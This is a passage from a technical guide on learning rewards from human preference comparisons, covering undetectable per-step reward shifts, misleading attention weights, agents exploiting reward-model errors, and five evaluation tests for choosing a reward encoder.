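Even with unlimited comparisons and no accidental features, a model with memory can learn the wrong reward for individual steps. Suppose it knows each step's position in a segment of $H$ steps, as a transformer with time embeddings does. Take any function $\Phi_t$ of the steps up to $t$, with $\Phi_0 = \Phi_H = 0$, and change the rewards to

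$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}.$$

The added terms cancel over the segment, so its total reward stays the same. Both sets of rewards therefore fit every comparison between full segments equally well.

For example, let $H$ be 100, let $\Phi_{99}$ be −5 when the robot is upside down at step 99, and let every other value be zero. When the robot is upside down at step 99, the reward at that step falls by 5 and the reward at step 100 rises by 5. These changes cancel, so no comparison can reveal them. But if the designer labels the agent's data with a sliding window and keeps only the last reward, the agent gets 5 extra points at almost every step it spends upside down.

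A trained network is unlikely to learn anything so extreme, but the comparisons don't prevent milder versions. A per-step network must give the same reward to the same state and action at every position, so it can't make this mistake unless its input shows the time. With sufficiently varied segments, the comparisons determine its rewards up to a constant.

The Preference Transformer's importance weights don't solve this problem, and they can mislead someone who reads them as an explanation. Suppose a four-step segment starts with the agent collecting a key and ends in the treasure zone. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 3, and the weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, so the score is 2.1. The weight is highest at the treasure, but the whole score depends on the first step, which has a weight of only 0.1. If the agent had walked past the key, the last reward would be 0 and so would the score.

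The peaks that Kim and colleagues found at a turn and a flip therefore don't show that those moments caused the score. A designer can test whether a moment contributed by changing it and scoring the segment again.

### Behaviour the labels never covered

Training an agent tends to expose errors in the reward model, because training favours behaviour with a high predicted reward. In the reaching task, the learned reward gave the spinning agent a return of 45.0 and a successful agent only 3.4, so agent training had worked as intended but the reward was wrong. The model distinguished a folded arm from a successful reach in the recordings, but it gave a high reward to an arm that folded and then spun.

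Offline algorithms limit this problem by keeping the agent close to the recorded behaviour. The large comparisons between encoders all used offline training, so they show little about how the same reward models would perform with an agent that explores freely. Tien and colleagues let their agents explore and found that even reward models with over 99% accuracy on held-out pairs sometimes produced poor agents.

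A larger encoder may be either more reliable or less reliable than a smaller one on unfamiliar behaviour. Pretraining can help it recognise a new scene, but a flexible network fitted to a few hundred comparisons can also give almost any score to a sequence it has never encountered. Testing on held-out pairs from the same recordings can't show which effect is stronger.

### Five tests, from cheapest to most expensive

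The first test compares the candidate encoders on pairs labelled by people who did not contribute to the training data. These people should receive the same instructions as the original labellers, because instructions change the answers. In a driving task, Yuan, Hao and colleagues raised the agreement between crowd workers' and experts' labels to 98% by showing the workers five worked examples and filtering out inaccurate labels.

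Several people should label each pair, so that their agreement rate shows how accurate a model could be. Suppose each person gives the majority's answer 90% of the time, independently of the others. Two people then agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of pairs, and no model can match a single person's answers more than 90% of the time. If a per-step network already reaches 89%, a larger encoder has almost nothing to gain on these pairs. If a history model is more accurate than a smaller model on the original labellers' pairs but not on the new labellers' pairs, it has probably learned the original labellers' habits, and the smaller model is the better choice.

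Next, the designer can limit how much history the model uses. Let it score each step from only the last $k$ steps, and measure the accuracy on held-out pairs for several values of $k$:

- If two steps do as well as 100, the model probably needs only speed or direction, and a per-step network with a short stack of observations should be enough.
- If accuracy keeps rising up to the longest window, the window may be too short, which is a reason to try a longer one or a recurrent network.

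A model trained on complete histories may do badly on shortened ones only because they are unfamiliar. Before changing the encoder, the designer should retrain the model on the shortened histories and check that the result holds. The earlier test with shuffled steps can then show whether order matters within the window. If order doesn't matter, a hand-made input may be able to replace the sequence model.

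Hand-made probe trajectories can reveal accidental features as well as check an LSTM's memory. Each probe should come in two versions that differ in one respect, such as the colour of the larger cube, the side of the face where the spoon stops, or whether an earlier event happened. Early and colleagues also wrote a probe in which the agent keeps charging after reaching maximum charge, to check that the memory stops rising at that point.

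If a history model doesn't distinguish the probes with the earlier event from those without it, its memory gives no benefit, even if its accuracy is high. The designer should then try another encoder or add a hand-made flag. If every encoder fails the colour probe, the problem is in the data, and the designer should collect comparisons in which colour and size aren't correlated or remove colour from the input.

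Adding label noise shows how much a model depends on clean labels. The designer reverses 10%, 20% and then 30% of the training labels at random, refits each encoder and tests it on unaltered pairs. If the true probability of a preference is $p$ and a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is reversed, the new probability is

$$p' = \tfrac12 + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\big(p - \tfrac12\big).$$

With 30% of the labels reversed ($\varepsilon = 0.3$), a preference of 90% becomes 66%. Detecting a nearly even preference then takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2 = 6.25$ times as many labels, so the test also roughly indicates how the encoder would perform with about a sixth of the labels.

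In *PrefMoE*, the filtered per-step ensemble overtook PrefMMT after the researchers reversed a further 20% of the labels. If the ranking of the candidate models changes at a noise level close to the labellers' real error rate, the designer should choose the model that performs better with the noisier labels, or collect more labels before using the other one.

The last and most expensive test is to train agents with the remaining candidate reward models and ask people to rank the agents' behavior. Kim and colleagues did this for the four mazes, with 40 sets of trajectories for each comparison. The evaluators did not know which reward model was used to train each agent, and they preferred the agents trained with the transformer to those trained with either alternative. But the evaluators were again the authors, and they skipped pairs in which both agents failed equally. New evaluators should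 do the ranking, and the designer should count the skipped pairs, because an agent can win most of the other comparisons and still fail often.

The number of separately trained agents matters more than the number of videos. If a designer trains eight agents with each reward model and pairs them at random, two equally good models would give a result at least as one-sided as 7 to 1 about 7% of the time, and 8 to 0 less than 1% of the time. Forty videos from a single pair of agents would be much weaker evidence about the reward models, because one lucky training run could decide all forty comparisons.

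If people can't tell the agents apart, the designer should choose the smaller reward model. If people clearly prefer the agents trained with one encoder's reward model, that preference should outweigh a small difference in held-out accuracy. The designer should also compare people's ranking with the reward model's scores. If the model scores its agent above recorded behaviour that people prefer, the agent has found an error in the reward. The designer should then add those comparisons to the training data, refit the candidates and repeat the test before choosing an encoder.
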